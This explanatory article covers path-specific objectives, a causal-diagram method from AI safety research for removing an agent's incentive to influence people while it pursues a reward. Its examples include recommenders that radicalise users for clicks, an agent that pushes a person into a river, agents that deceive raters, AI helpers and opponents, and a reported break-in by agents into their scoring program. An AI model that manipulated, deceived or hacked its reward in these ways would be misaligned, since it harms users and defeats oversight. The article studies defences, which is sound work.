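# Path-specific objectives: AI agents that count their influence only along intended causal pathways

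## How an agent's reward can come to depend on changing people

A path-specific objective is a goal for training an AI agent that counts the agent's influence on its reward only along certain chains of cause and effect. The idea comes from AI safety research and concerns agents whose reward depends on how people react to them. Such an agent can get more reward by doing its task better, but also by changing people so that they react more favourably or more predictably. A path-specific objective aims to remove the incentive to change people while keeping the incentive to do the task.

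The usual example is a content recommender, a program that picks posts for a user of a social network and receives a reward for every click. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use it throughout *Agent Incentives*. The designers want posts that suit the interests the user already has. But polarising posts may change the user's opinions in a way that makes clicks easier to get, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. Clicks gained either way earn the same reward. Present-day agents can put great effort into their scores. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the program that scored them, more than to steal the answers.

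### Causal graphs and potential responses

To find out whether a recommender gains by changing users' opinions, the analysis starts from a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A small version of the example has three variables: the posts shown ($D$), the user's opinion after reading them ($O$) and the clicks ($U$). An arrow runs from $D$ to $O$ because posts can change opinions, and another runs from $O$ to $U$ because people with different opinions click on different things. An arrow also runs directly from $D$ to $U$ because even a user whose opinions never change is more likely to click on some posts than others.

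A structural causal model adds a rule for setting the value of each node. Here the rules are $O = f_O(D, E_O)$ and $U = f_U(D, O, E_U)$, where $E_O$ and $E_U$ stand for everything the model leaves out, such as the user's mood or what friends have been saying. All the randomness in the model comes from these outside factors, so their values and the posts together determine the opinion and the clicks.

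The notation $do(X = x)$ describes an intervention that replaces the rule for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other rule unchanged. This is different from observing that $X$ equals $x$. A recommender that tailors posts to its users will show political posts mostly to people who already hold strong political opinions, so political posts and strong opinions will appear together in its logs even if no post has ever changed anybody's mind. Under $do(D = \text{political})$, the user's existing opinions don't affect which posts appear, so the posts cause any difference in $O$ between this intervention and $do(D = \text{apolitical})$.

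The potential response $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have under $do(D = d)$. The analysis of incentives depends on nesting potential responses. For example, $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks when the recommender shows the posts it actually chose, but the user holds the opinion that some other posts $d$ would have produced. Here $d$ affects clicks only through the user's opinion.

For example, suppose apolitical posts leave a user's opinions mild, political posts make them strong, and the user's daily clicks are as follows.

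| | Mild opinions | Strong opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 5 | 2 |
| Political posts | 4 | 9 |

A recommender that shows apolitical posts gets 5 clicks. One that shows political posts gets 9, because the posts have strengthened the user's opinions by the time the user clicks. The nested response with $d$ = apolitical keeps the posts political but gives the user the mild opinions that apolitical posts would have left, and the result is 4 clicks. With mild opinions, the user clicks slightly less on political posts than on apolitical ones, so the whole advantage of political posts comes from changing the user's opinions.

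### The instrumental control incentive

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are decisions, which the agent makes, and others are utilities, whose expected sum the agent maximizes. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Everitt and colleagues call the remaining nodes structure nodes. An arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it decides, and a policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns this information into a decision. The decision node has no rule until the designer or the training process supplies a policy. The diagram and its rules then form an ordinary causal model, and interventions and nested responses apply to it as before.

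With these pieces it is possible to say what it means for an agent to have a reason to control something. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if it can affect $X$ and, through $X$, its own utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the formal version with a thought experiment. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in every other way. If the copy that works through $X$ makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there. In symbols, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

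$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U \mid pa_D\,\right],$$

where $pa_D$ is the information the agent has when it decides and $d$ is a decision it could have made. The left side is the expected utility when $X$ alone behaves as if the agent had chosen $d$. The right side is the expected utility under the optimal policy itself. For the invented user the two sides are 4 and 9, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

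The definition requires both that the variable is useful to the agent and that the agent can affect it. A man deciding whether to run his lawn sprinkler would gain from controlling the weather, but the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it.

To check for the incentive directly, one would need the rules and the probabilities, and designers seldom have them. The main result of *Agent Incentives* on this point needs only the arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through $X$:

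$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

The dashed arrows stand for chains of any length. The first half of the proof shows that the incentive requires a path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. Changing the decision cannot change $X$ if no path leads from $D$ to $X$, and changing $X$ cannot change $U$ if no path leads from $X$ to $U$. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for all values of the outside factors, so the two sides of the definition are equal and there is no incentive. The other half needs only one example with the incentive for each diagram that has such a path. In this example, the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, while forcing $X$ to behave as if the decision had been 0 gives a utility of 0.

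A diagram admits an incentive if some set of rules compatible with its arrows produces that incentive, though the real rules may not. Suppose the 4 in the table were a 9. Opinions would still affect clicks on apolitical posts, so the diagram would keep its arrow from $O$ to $U$. But the best policy would still be to show political posts, which would now get 9 clicks whatever the user thinks, so the incentive would disappear. A path therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, while a correct diagram without one rules the incentive out.

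### Opinions and clicks

The recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives* has five nodes, compared with three in the simpler version. The user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, which the recommender uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions together determine the influenced opinions, and clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. Clicks are the utility, and the influenced opinions are the only other variable on a directed path from the posts to the clicks. The recommender can therefore have an incentive to influence both, but the designers wanted only the incentive to influence clicks. The recommender would also gain from changing the original opinions, since they affect clicks, but it can't, because no arrow leads from the posts back to them.

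Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the causal link from posts to opinions on a real platform. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off, had found no political effects. Nature Asia's press release on the X study, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), reports that nearly 5,000 users took part and that the shift in opinions persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. This persistence may partly explain why the Meta experiments found no effects, since switching an algorithm off need not undo the changes it has already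 caused.

So the feed changed opinions, but it may not have gained clicks by changing them. The posts could have directly caused both the extra engagement and the shift in opinion, without either causing the other. Ward, Everitt and colleagues at the Causal Incentives Working Group, who apply causal diagrams to AI safety, also say it is unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative.

The same test applies to a language model that learns from human ratings. A rater has to read an answer before rating it, so a path runs from the answer through the rater's beliefs to the rating. Ward and colleagues give the example of a summary that earns a good rating because it sounds credible, although it misses key points. A single exchange is enough to create the incentive, though they expect a stronger effect over longer interactions. A common remedy, known as scalable oversight, is to give the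 rater an AI helper that points out errors and warns of attempts at manipulation. The helper may make deception harder, but the path through the rater's beliefs remains, and a second path now runs through the helper, so the model may also gain by deceiving the helper. A good helper might leave the model very little to gain from deception, but the test would not show this because the diagram is the same however good the helper is.

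The test also requires the right arrows in the diagram. Designers may not know them, although Everitt and colleagues note that many follow from the designers' own design choices. Leaving opinions out of the diagram doesn't help, because the arrow from posts to clicks then carries both effects and there is no opinion node to test. The theorem also covers only one decision by one agent. Analysts can extend it to longer tasks by fixing the policy behind every decision except one, or by treating a whole policy as a single decision.

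When a system has several learning components, one of them can act as if it were trying to control something even though no causal path to its utility runs through that thing. In a common design for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), one component, the actor, chooses actions to raise its utility, which is the score it gets from another component, the critic. The critic learns to predict the true reward. No path to the critic's score runs through the state of the world, but the actor ends up choosing actions as if it were trying to control that state, because the critic has learned which states lead to high reward.

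### Why leaving opinions out of the reward does not help

The reward in the recommender example counts clicks and has no term for opinions. The recommender still has an incentive to change users' opinions, because a causal path runs from its recommendations through those opinions to clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this point to tasks with many steps by dividing the state of the world into a part $Z$ that the designers do not want the agent to exploit and a part $S$ that contains everything else. Even if the reward depends only on $S$, the agent has a reason to influence $Z$ whenever $Z$ later affects $S$. For example, a recommender that shifts users' opinions today can get more clicks tomorrow. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a way of training agents step by step, applies the path test to this kind of task and finds that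 an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from its present action to the end of the task.

Fixing this by adding a bonus for good opinions or a penalty for bad ones requires someone to say which opinions are good. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state delicate when it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They give several reasons for the first difficulty. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or there may be one that the designers can't be trusted to specify. Even a reward that is easy to write may be impossible to enforce. If $Z$ is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also alter the part that would have penalized the alteration. If $Z$ is the market price of an asset, deliberately pushing it towards any target may be illegal.

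### Not changing opinions, keeping them constant, and not using them

A designer who gives up on ranking opinions can still require that the recommender leave people's opinions alone, but this requirement has at least three meanings, which lead to different agents.

One aim is to keep the agent from changing the user's opinions, and impact penalties are designed for this. The designer subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the difference between the user's opinions after the agent's posts and the opinions the user would have had if the agent had done nothing or taken some safe default action. As Ward and colleagues point out, this leaves an instrumental control incentive in place, because the penalty creates another path from posts through opinions to reward. The agent still has an incentive to push the opinions and now also has one to hold them near the baseline, and the size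 of the penalty determines which is stronger. In the table above, with apolitical posts as the baseline, a penalty of 3 clicks leaves political posts ahead by 6 to 5, so the recommender continues to radicalise the user. A penalty of 5 clicks stops it. But a heavy penalty also discourages welcome changes. A user who sees a post about astronomy may take up astronomy, so an agent penalised for every departure from the baseline gains by hiding that post.

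Keeping opinions constant is stricter, because any change from the user's current opinions counts, whoever causes it. Suppose the user's friends have started talking about politics, and the user's opinions would grow strong even without the recommender. An agent that loses reward whenever opinions change has a reason to counteract the friends by showing posts that weaken the user's opinions, which is the kind of deliberate influence the designer set out to prevent.

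A path-specific objective is meant only to keep the agent from using opinions as a means of getting clicks. Ward and colleagues write that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". The objective scores each choice of posts as if the user's opinions were those that a default choice would have left, so the agent gets no credit for clicks it wins by changing opinions and no penalty for changing them. With apolitical posts as the default, political posts score 4 clicks and apolitical ones 5, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. If the friends have made the user's opinions strong in the meantime, political posts score 9 and apolitical ones 2, so it shows political posts. The recommender adapts to changes in the user's opinions but has no incentive to cause or prevent them.

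Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent that does not use the person's position as a means to its goal takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way because the path is now clear. By contrast, an agent trying to keep the person's position constant would have a reason to stop them from stepping aside.

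An agent without an instrumental control incentive over opinions can still change them as a side effect of choosing good posts. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the term "impact incentive" for the tendency to influence something, whether as a means to utility or as a by-product. Removing an instrumental control incentive addresses only influence as a means.

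## The path-specific objective, defined and calculated

Scoring political posts as if the user still held mild opinions combines one action with the consequences of another. Causal statistics had a rule for this well before anyone applied it to AI agents. The rule comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001 and takes its examples from medicine, business and employment law.

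### Direct and indirect effects

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may make the drug work better or worse. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and needs to know whether the drug would still work. A trial that compares patients with and without the drug measures its total effect, including the effect of the extra aspirin. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would remove that contribution, but real patients take different amounts and would still do so without the side effect. The manufacturer therefore needs to know what would happen if each patient took the drug and the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

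Pearl calls the answer the natural direct effect. Write $x$ for taking the drug, $\bar x$ for the default of not taking it, $Z$ for the amount of aspirin and $Y$ for recovery. Then

$$\text{natural direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{x,\,Z_{\bar x}}\,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{\bar x}\,\right].$$

The nested response $Y_{x, Z_{\bar x}}$ is the patient's recovery with the drug, but with the aspirin intake they would have had without the drug. It can differ greatly from recovery at a fixed dose of aspirin. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the headache the patient would take no aspirin. At a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug would appear to work.

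To remove the side effect, the manufacturer would remove only the drug's influence on headaches, which is an arrow in the causal graph, not a variable. Patients would still get headaches for other reasons. Likewise, removing a recommender's influence on a user's opinions would not stop those opinions from changing for other reasons.

The natural indirect effect keeps the action at its default and lets only the intermediate variable respond to the new action. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The indirect effect through attendance is the difference between ordinary test results and the results students would get if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed as though it were online. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over $X$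 when its decision has a natural indirect effect on utility through $X$ under every optimal policy.

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects in linear models, but not in general, so a designer can't always find the direct effect by measuring the total and subtracting the part that runs through opinions. The user from the earlier example gives apolitical posts 5 clicks with mild opinions and 2 with strong ones, and political posts 4 and 9. With apolitical posts as the default, the total effect of switching to political posts is $9 - 5 = 4$. The direct effect is $4 - 5 = -1$. The indirect effect is $2 - 5 = -3$, because strong opinions make this user click less on apolitical posts. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to $-4$, not $4$. Strong opinions raise clicks only in combination with political posts, and neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes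 that combination.

In Pearl's general formula, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from the new action back to the default. Here that is $-1 - (4 - 9) = 4$. A designer who subtracted the ordinary indirect effect from the total would get $4 - (-3) = 7$ and wrongly conclude that political posts are much better even without their influence on opinions. The correct value is the direct effect of $-1$, which the designer can calculate by evaluating the nested response.

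### Switching off arrows instead of fixing variables

The distinction between "direct" and "indirect" effects is too coarse when several causal chains cross. Suppose $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. We want to measure how much of the effect of $X$ on $Y$ travels along the chain $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant would break the chain, since both have to change for the effect to pass along it. But $Z$ also affects $Y$ directly, and we have to exclude that influence.

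Pearl's solution lets the same variable have different values for different arrows. The analyst first chooses a subgraph $G'$, the set of arrows along which the effect should count, then runs the model under the default $\bar x$ and records the value of every variable. The analyst then runs the model again with $x$. Each variable follows its usual rule, but the rule uses the new value of a cause if the arrow from that cause is in $G'$ and the recorded default value otherwise. The path-specific effect is the final value of $Y$ in this mixed run minus its value in the default run.

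For example, let the rules be $Z = X$, $W = Z + 2X$ and $Y = W(1 + Z)$, and let $X$ change from 0 to 1. Under the default, all the variables are 0. In an ordinary run with $X = 1$, $Z$ is 1, $W$ is 3 and $Y$ is 6, so the total effect is 6. In the mixed run, $Z$ is also 1. The rule for $W$ uses the new value of $Z$ but the old value of $X$, which gives $1 + 0 = 1$. The rule for $Y$ uses the new value of $W$ but the old value of $Z$, which gives $1 \times (1 + 0) = 1$. The effect along the chosen chain is therefore 1 out of the total of 6. Because the rule for $W$ uses $Z = 1$ and the rule for $Y$ uses $Z = 0$, no intervention that sets $Z$ to a single value could reproduce this run.

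In symbols, let $pa_i(G')$ be the causes of variable $i$ whose arrows are in $G'$, and $\overline{pa}_i$ the default values of its other causes. The rule $f_i$ becomes

$$f_i^{*} = f_i\big(\,pa_i(G'),\ \overline{pa}_i,\ \varepsilon\,\big),$$

and the path-specific effect of $x$ on $Y$ is the total effect of $x$ in the model with these new rules. Here $\varepsilon$ stands for the outside factors, which must be identical in both runs. For a recommender this means the same user in the same mood, once with the default posts and once with the new ones, which a designer can arrange in a simulation but not with a real person.

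### From an effect to an objective

An effect becomes an objective when an agent chooses the action that maximizes it. For a recommender that acts once, the designer only has to leave the arrow from posts to opinions out of $G'$ and keep the one from posts to clicks. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe this as replacing the agent's real decision with a baseline decision wherever the agent should ignore the real decision's effect.

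Tasks with many steps need more care, because an action can influence a delicate state by roundabout routes and because its value depends on what the agent does afterwards. In the general model of Farquhar and colleagues, the agent takes an action $A_t$ at each step $t$ after observing the delicate state $Z_t$ and the rest of the state $S_t$. The action and both parts of the state then affect both parts of the next state. The path-specific objective for $A_t$ requires a subgraph $G'$, a default action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ for all later actions. The policy is the one the agent currently expects to follow. Fixing it leaves a single decision, so the path test applies. The objective is then the path-specific effect on total utility $\mathcal{U}$ of taking action $a$ instead of $\bar a$:

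$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon).$$

To protect the delicate state, $G'$ leaves out the arrows to the next delicate state from actions and from the rest of the state, starting at step $t$. If $G'$ kept the arrows from the rest of the state, a recommender could persuade a user to join a discussion group, which is part of $S$, and let the group change the user's opinions. $G'$ keeps the arrows out of the delicate state, so in the agent's calculation opinions still affect clicks, and a person standing on a path still blocks it.

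Proposition 1 in the same paper reduces all this to one nested response. Up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the whole future course of the delicate state under the default action. The proof follows from Pearl's construction. With the two kinds of arrow gone, no chain leads from the action to any later delicate state, so each of those states has the value it would have had under $\bar a$. Every other variable follows its usual rule, with $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ in place of the real delicate states. The constant is the utility of the default action, which Pearl's definition subtracts. It is the same for every candidate action and so never changes which one is best. In the recommender example, political posts score $-1$ and apolitical ones 0 if the designer subtracts it,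 or 4 and 5 otherwise.

A program can therefore score an action by first simulating the future under the default and storing the delicate state at each step. It then simulates the future under the candidate action, replacing the delicate state at each step with the stored value, and sums the rewards from this second simulation to get the score. If the program instead used the delicate states that the candidate action produces, the score would be the ordinary expected return. The two kinds of training thus differ only in the values used for $Z$. Choosing the default is a separate design problem.

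### Why the agent has no incentive over the delicate state

An agent trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive over $Z$, even though its actions still affect $Z$ in the real world and the real diagram still has a path from the action through $Z$ to the reward. An incentive depends on what the agent is optimizing, and this agent's policy is optimal for the modified model, not the real one, so the relevant diagram is $G'$. By the path test, $G'$ admits no such incentive because it has no directed path from the action to $Z$.

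The nested response in the definition of the incentive gives the same result. In the modified model, $Z$ has its default value whatever the agent does, so letting only $Z$ respond to a different action changes nothing. Political posts score 4 in both cases, whereas in the original problem they scored 9 and 4.

The path-specific objective changes only which consequences the agent gets credit for, so the agent can still observe the delicate state. Hiding a user's present opinions from a recommender would make it worse at choosing posts and would not reliably remove the incentive to change them, since the recommender could still learn that some posts lead to more clicks later. The proposition does not limit the size of side effects on $Z$.

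### Cat posts and panda posts

A recommender that plans a series of posts has more to gain from changing a user's opinions than one that shows a single post. Suppose the recommender suggests five posts in turn. A link to the next suggestion appears at the bottom of each page, and the user either clicks it or leaves the site. The recommender's reward is the number of clicks.

This user clicks on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. A link to a panda post at first has a lower probability, 0.4. But a user who has read one panda post becomes fond of pandas and will click on every panda link after that. The expected number of clicks is the sum of the probabilities that the user gets as far as each link and clicks it:

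$$\text{five cat posts:}\quad 0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

$$\text{five panda posts:}\quad 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.0$$

An ordinary recommender shows pandas because the resulting change of opinion makes the next four clicks certain, which outweighs a slightly lower chance of the first click. No mixture of cats and pandas does better. For instance, showing one cat post and then pandas gives $0.5 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.4) = 1.3$ clicks.

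Now let the user's opinions be the delicate state and five cat posts the default. Cat posts leave the user's view of pandas as it was, so under the path-specific objective every panda link has a probability of 0.4, including those after the first:

$$\text{five panda posts, opinions at default:}\quad 0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$$

Cats still score 0.97, so the recommender now shows cats instead of pandas. Of the 2.0 clicks that pandas would actually earn, about 1.34 come from the change in the user's opinions, and the recommender gets no credit for those. Showing cats earns about one fewer click per session. For a user who already liked pandas, five panda posts would score 5, and the recommender would show them.

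Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender of this kind in *Agent Incentives*. Its reward is the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than the number of real clicks. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective that holds the delicate state fixed at its present value. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, which it can do by finding posts that suit the user but not by changing the user's opinions.

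All of this depends on the prediction model describing users' original opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn against a model whose training data already contain the effects of earlier posts. In the panda example, if 100 users start the series, 40 click on the first link and the same 40 click on the other four. The site's logs then contain 260 panda links and 200 clicks, a rate of 77 percent. If the model used this rate as the users' original interest in pandas, it would predict about 2.4 clicks from five panda posts, and the recommender would go back to showing them, even though the diagram has no path through influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it on its own, which would recover the 50 and 40 percent.

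### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in the very small simulated world with the ice-cream cone and the person standing on the path beside the river. The delicate state is the person's position, and the agent can take three actions, with the following results.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
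| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The ordinary agent, which pushes the person and then takes the short way, gets a return of 10. The experimenters also calculated a corrected return that subtracts 11 for pushing the person, giving this agent $-1$. They could have trained the agent on the corrected return in a world this simple, but they used it only for evaluation because the method is meant for delicate states for which nobody can write such a penalty.

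The path-specific agent scores its actions with the person's position held at its current value. While the person is on the path, the short way scores 0, even straight after a push, because the calculation keeps the person on the path. The long way scores 1, so it is the best choice until an accident puts the person in the river and changes the current value.

To produce such accidents, the experimenters gave the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person without choosing to. The average results were as follows.

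| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Path-specific score | Reward with the penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Long way, or short way after an accident | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The random actions raise the average reward from 1 to 1.43 because an accidental push opens the way to the reward of 10. They lower the corrected return to 0.9 because each push subtracts 11. An agent that pushes the person by accident ends up with $10 - 11 = -1$ if it then takes the short way, and $1 - 11 = -10$ if it still takes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that adapting to the accident is better than ignoring it and is often what a designer would want. The agent therefore benefits from its own mistakes. It does not make them on purpose because it scores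 a push as if the person were still on the path, so the later reward of 10 never counts in favour of pushing.

The objective also does little to discourage harm. Because the payoffs include no penalty for delay, the agent calculates that barging and then taking the long way earns $0 + 1 = 1$, the same as taking the long way at once. It therefore has no reason either to push the person or to avoid pushing them. If it broke the tie by pushing, it would find the person in the river at the next step and take the short way. A small penalty for each step would make the agent prefer taking the long way at once, but in general an agent that is merely indifferent to a delicate state needs some other reason not to damage it.

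### Two signalling games

The barging world has a way to earn reward that doesn't go through the delicate state. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares a game that has such a route with one that doesn't. In both games, the delicate variable is the decision of a second player, whom the agent might deceive. The paper's algorithm removes the arrow from the agent's action to the second player's decision, draws that decision from a fixed "natural" distribution, and trains the agent in the resulting game.

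In the first game, the agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the agent knows which. It either defends or retreats. The other player sees this action and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the agent is weak. The agent gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. An ordinary agent does best by always defending. A weak agent then looks the same as a strong one, and the other player never attacks because it attacks only when the agent retreats. This policy earns the agent $2 + 0.9 = 2.9$ points on average.

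Once the arrow is removed, the agent's action no longer affects its chance of being attacked in training. The action only determines whether the agent gets the point for acting according to type, so a weak agent learns to retreat. In the real game, retreating reveals that the agent is weak, and the other player attacks. The honest policy earns $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$ points, so the agent loses very little by being honest.

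In the second game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to the other player, who has to guess the number. The agent usually scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it can score more by getting the other player to guess the next number up. All its points depend on the guess, which it can influence only through the report. With the arrow from the report to the guess removed, every policy earns the same, so the agent learns neither to deceive nor to report the number truthfully.

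Sahbane and colleagues got better results in this game with a method called shielding, which leaves the causal graph intact and tests each candidate policy for deception. The test uses a formal definition of deception, which requires that the agent intentionally cause the other player's decision and that the other player hold a false belief the agent does not share. If a policy fails, the agent keeps the last safe one. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from. The test also went through every possible setting of the game, which would quickly become impractical in larger games. The comparison covered only single-round games against an opponent with a fixed policy.

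## Choosing what would have happened otherwise

A path-specific objective scores an action using a value for the delicate state that the action did not produce. In the panda example, this value came from a default of five cat posts, and in the barging world it was the person's present position. These are two of the three kinds of baseline that Farquhar and colleagues describe, and the choice of baseline can change which action scores best.

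### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. The designer picks a default policy $\bar\pi$ that they trust, simulates the world under it from the present state $(s_t, z_t)$, and uses the delicate state that the simulation produces $n$ steps later:

$$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t).$$

For a recommender, this requires a simulator that can predict how people's opinions would develop if they saw posts that the site never showed them.

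A state baseline replaces the simulator with a rule, $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$, for how the delicate state tends to change. The rule doesn't include a policy, but the designer has to know how the state usually drifts. For example, in a simulated news recommender, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

The last option is to freeze the delicate state at its present value, $\bar z = z_t$. This only requires measuring the state, and it suits states that would change little anyway.

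The user from the earlier table shows how the three can disagree. With mild opinions this user gives apolitical posts 5 clicks and political posts 4, and with strong opinions 2 and 9. Suppose the recommender has to schedule next week's posts today, an election is coming, and with probability $p$ the user's opinions will have become strong by then whatever the recommender does. The scores are

$$\text{political: } 4(1-p) + 9p = 4 + 5p, \qquad \text{apolitical: } 5(1-p) + 2p = 5 - 3p,$$

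so political posts win as soon as $p$ exceeds one eighth.

Freezing the opinions means setting $p = 0$. The recommender then schedules apolitical posts even if the election is almost certain to harden the user's opinions, and it keeps misjudging the user until it next measures those opinions. With a state baseline, the designer chooses $p$ and may get it wrong. If the true probability is 5 percent but the designer assumes 20 percent, political posts score 5.0 and apolitical posts 4.4. The recommender therefore shows political posts, which radicalise a user who would probably have stayed mild. It has no incentive to radicalise the user, since nothing it does can alter the assumed 20 percent, but acting on that overestimate makes radicalisation more likely.

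A policy baseline calculates $p$ by simulating a default policy, so the result depends on which default the designers choose. If they chose the site's old recommender, and that recommender showed political posts, the simulated opinions would be strong and political posts would win by 9 to 2. The new recommender would then influence opinions as the old one did, though it wouldn't be optimizing for that influence.

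In the simulated news recommender, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. The policy baseline, which used a recommender that picked topics at random, did slightly better than the others. None increased training time by more than 15 percent.

### What the baseline must not depend on

Whichever baseline the designer chooses, $\bar z$ must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. Suppose a state baseline forecasts a user's opinions from the discussion groups the user belongs to. If the forecast uses the groups at the time of the decision, the recommender can't change it. If it uses the groups a week later, a new path runs from the posts through the groups and the forecast to the score. The recommender could then raise its score by steering the user into a group whose members usually have strong opinions, even though the user's real opinions never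 enter the calculation.

The baseline also must not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning. Farquhar and colleagues require this because the standard proofs that training converges assume a fixed objective. In the example, a recommender that used its own current policy as the baseline would assume strong opinions when scoring political posts if it already showed them, and mild opinions if it did not. Either policy would then look optimal, and which one the recommender learned would depend on where training started. Some designs, including decoupled approval, nevertheless use the agent's own policy as a baseline.

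### Freezing preferences

The recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed in *Agent Incentives* earns reward for predicted clicks and uses the fixed-state baseline. Carey and colleagues suggest two ways to keep opinion change out of the recommender's prediction model: assume that a user's response to one post does not depend on the others, or train the model on data from users who each saw only one post. They also warn about proxies. If the posts that keep users on the site longest also harden their opinions, a recommender with an incentive to lengthen visits will show the same posts as one with an incentive to harden opinions.

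Some preferences do stay stable for long periods. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread their own descriptions, written roughly 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave, and 488 of them (92 percent) agreed that these still represented their preferences. However, rereading one's own answer may encourage agreement, and preferences about AI behaviour may be more stable than political opinions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A designer who freezes the present value of a preference may therefore be freezing an answer that depends on how the question was asked.

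Freezing preferences that would have changed can hold people back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems strongly aligned to users' historical preferences become outdated as society changes, and that their widespread use could slow that change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call a related effect reward lock-in. In their example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but would always want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. A system that freezes Bob's original preferences doesn't show him any. If the system instead freezes his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, although he would return to his original views if it stopped.

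Carroll and colleagues conclude that optimizing a person's initial preferences can create incentives for influence. This is compatible with the claim that freezing removes them, because the two claims use "incentive" differently. The second system gets no credit for what Bob comes to believe later. It shows him conspiracy theories because the frozen Bob likes them, and his continued belief is a side effect. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive over his beliefs, but that does not protect him from the side effect.

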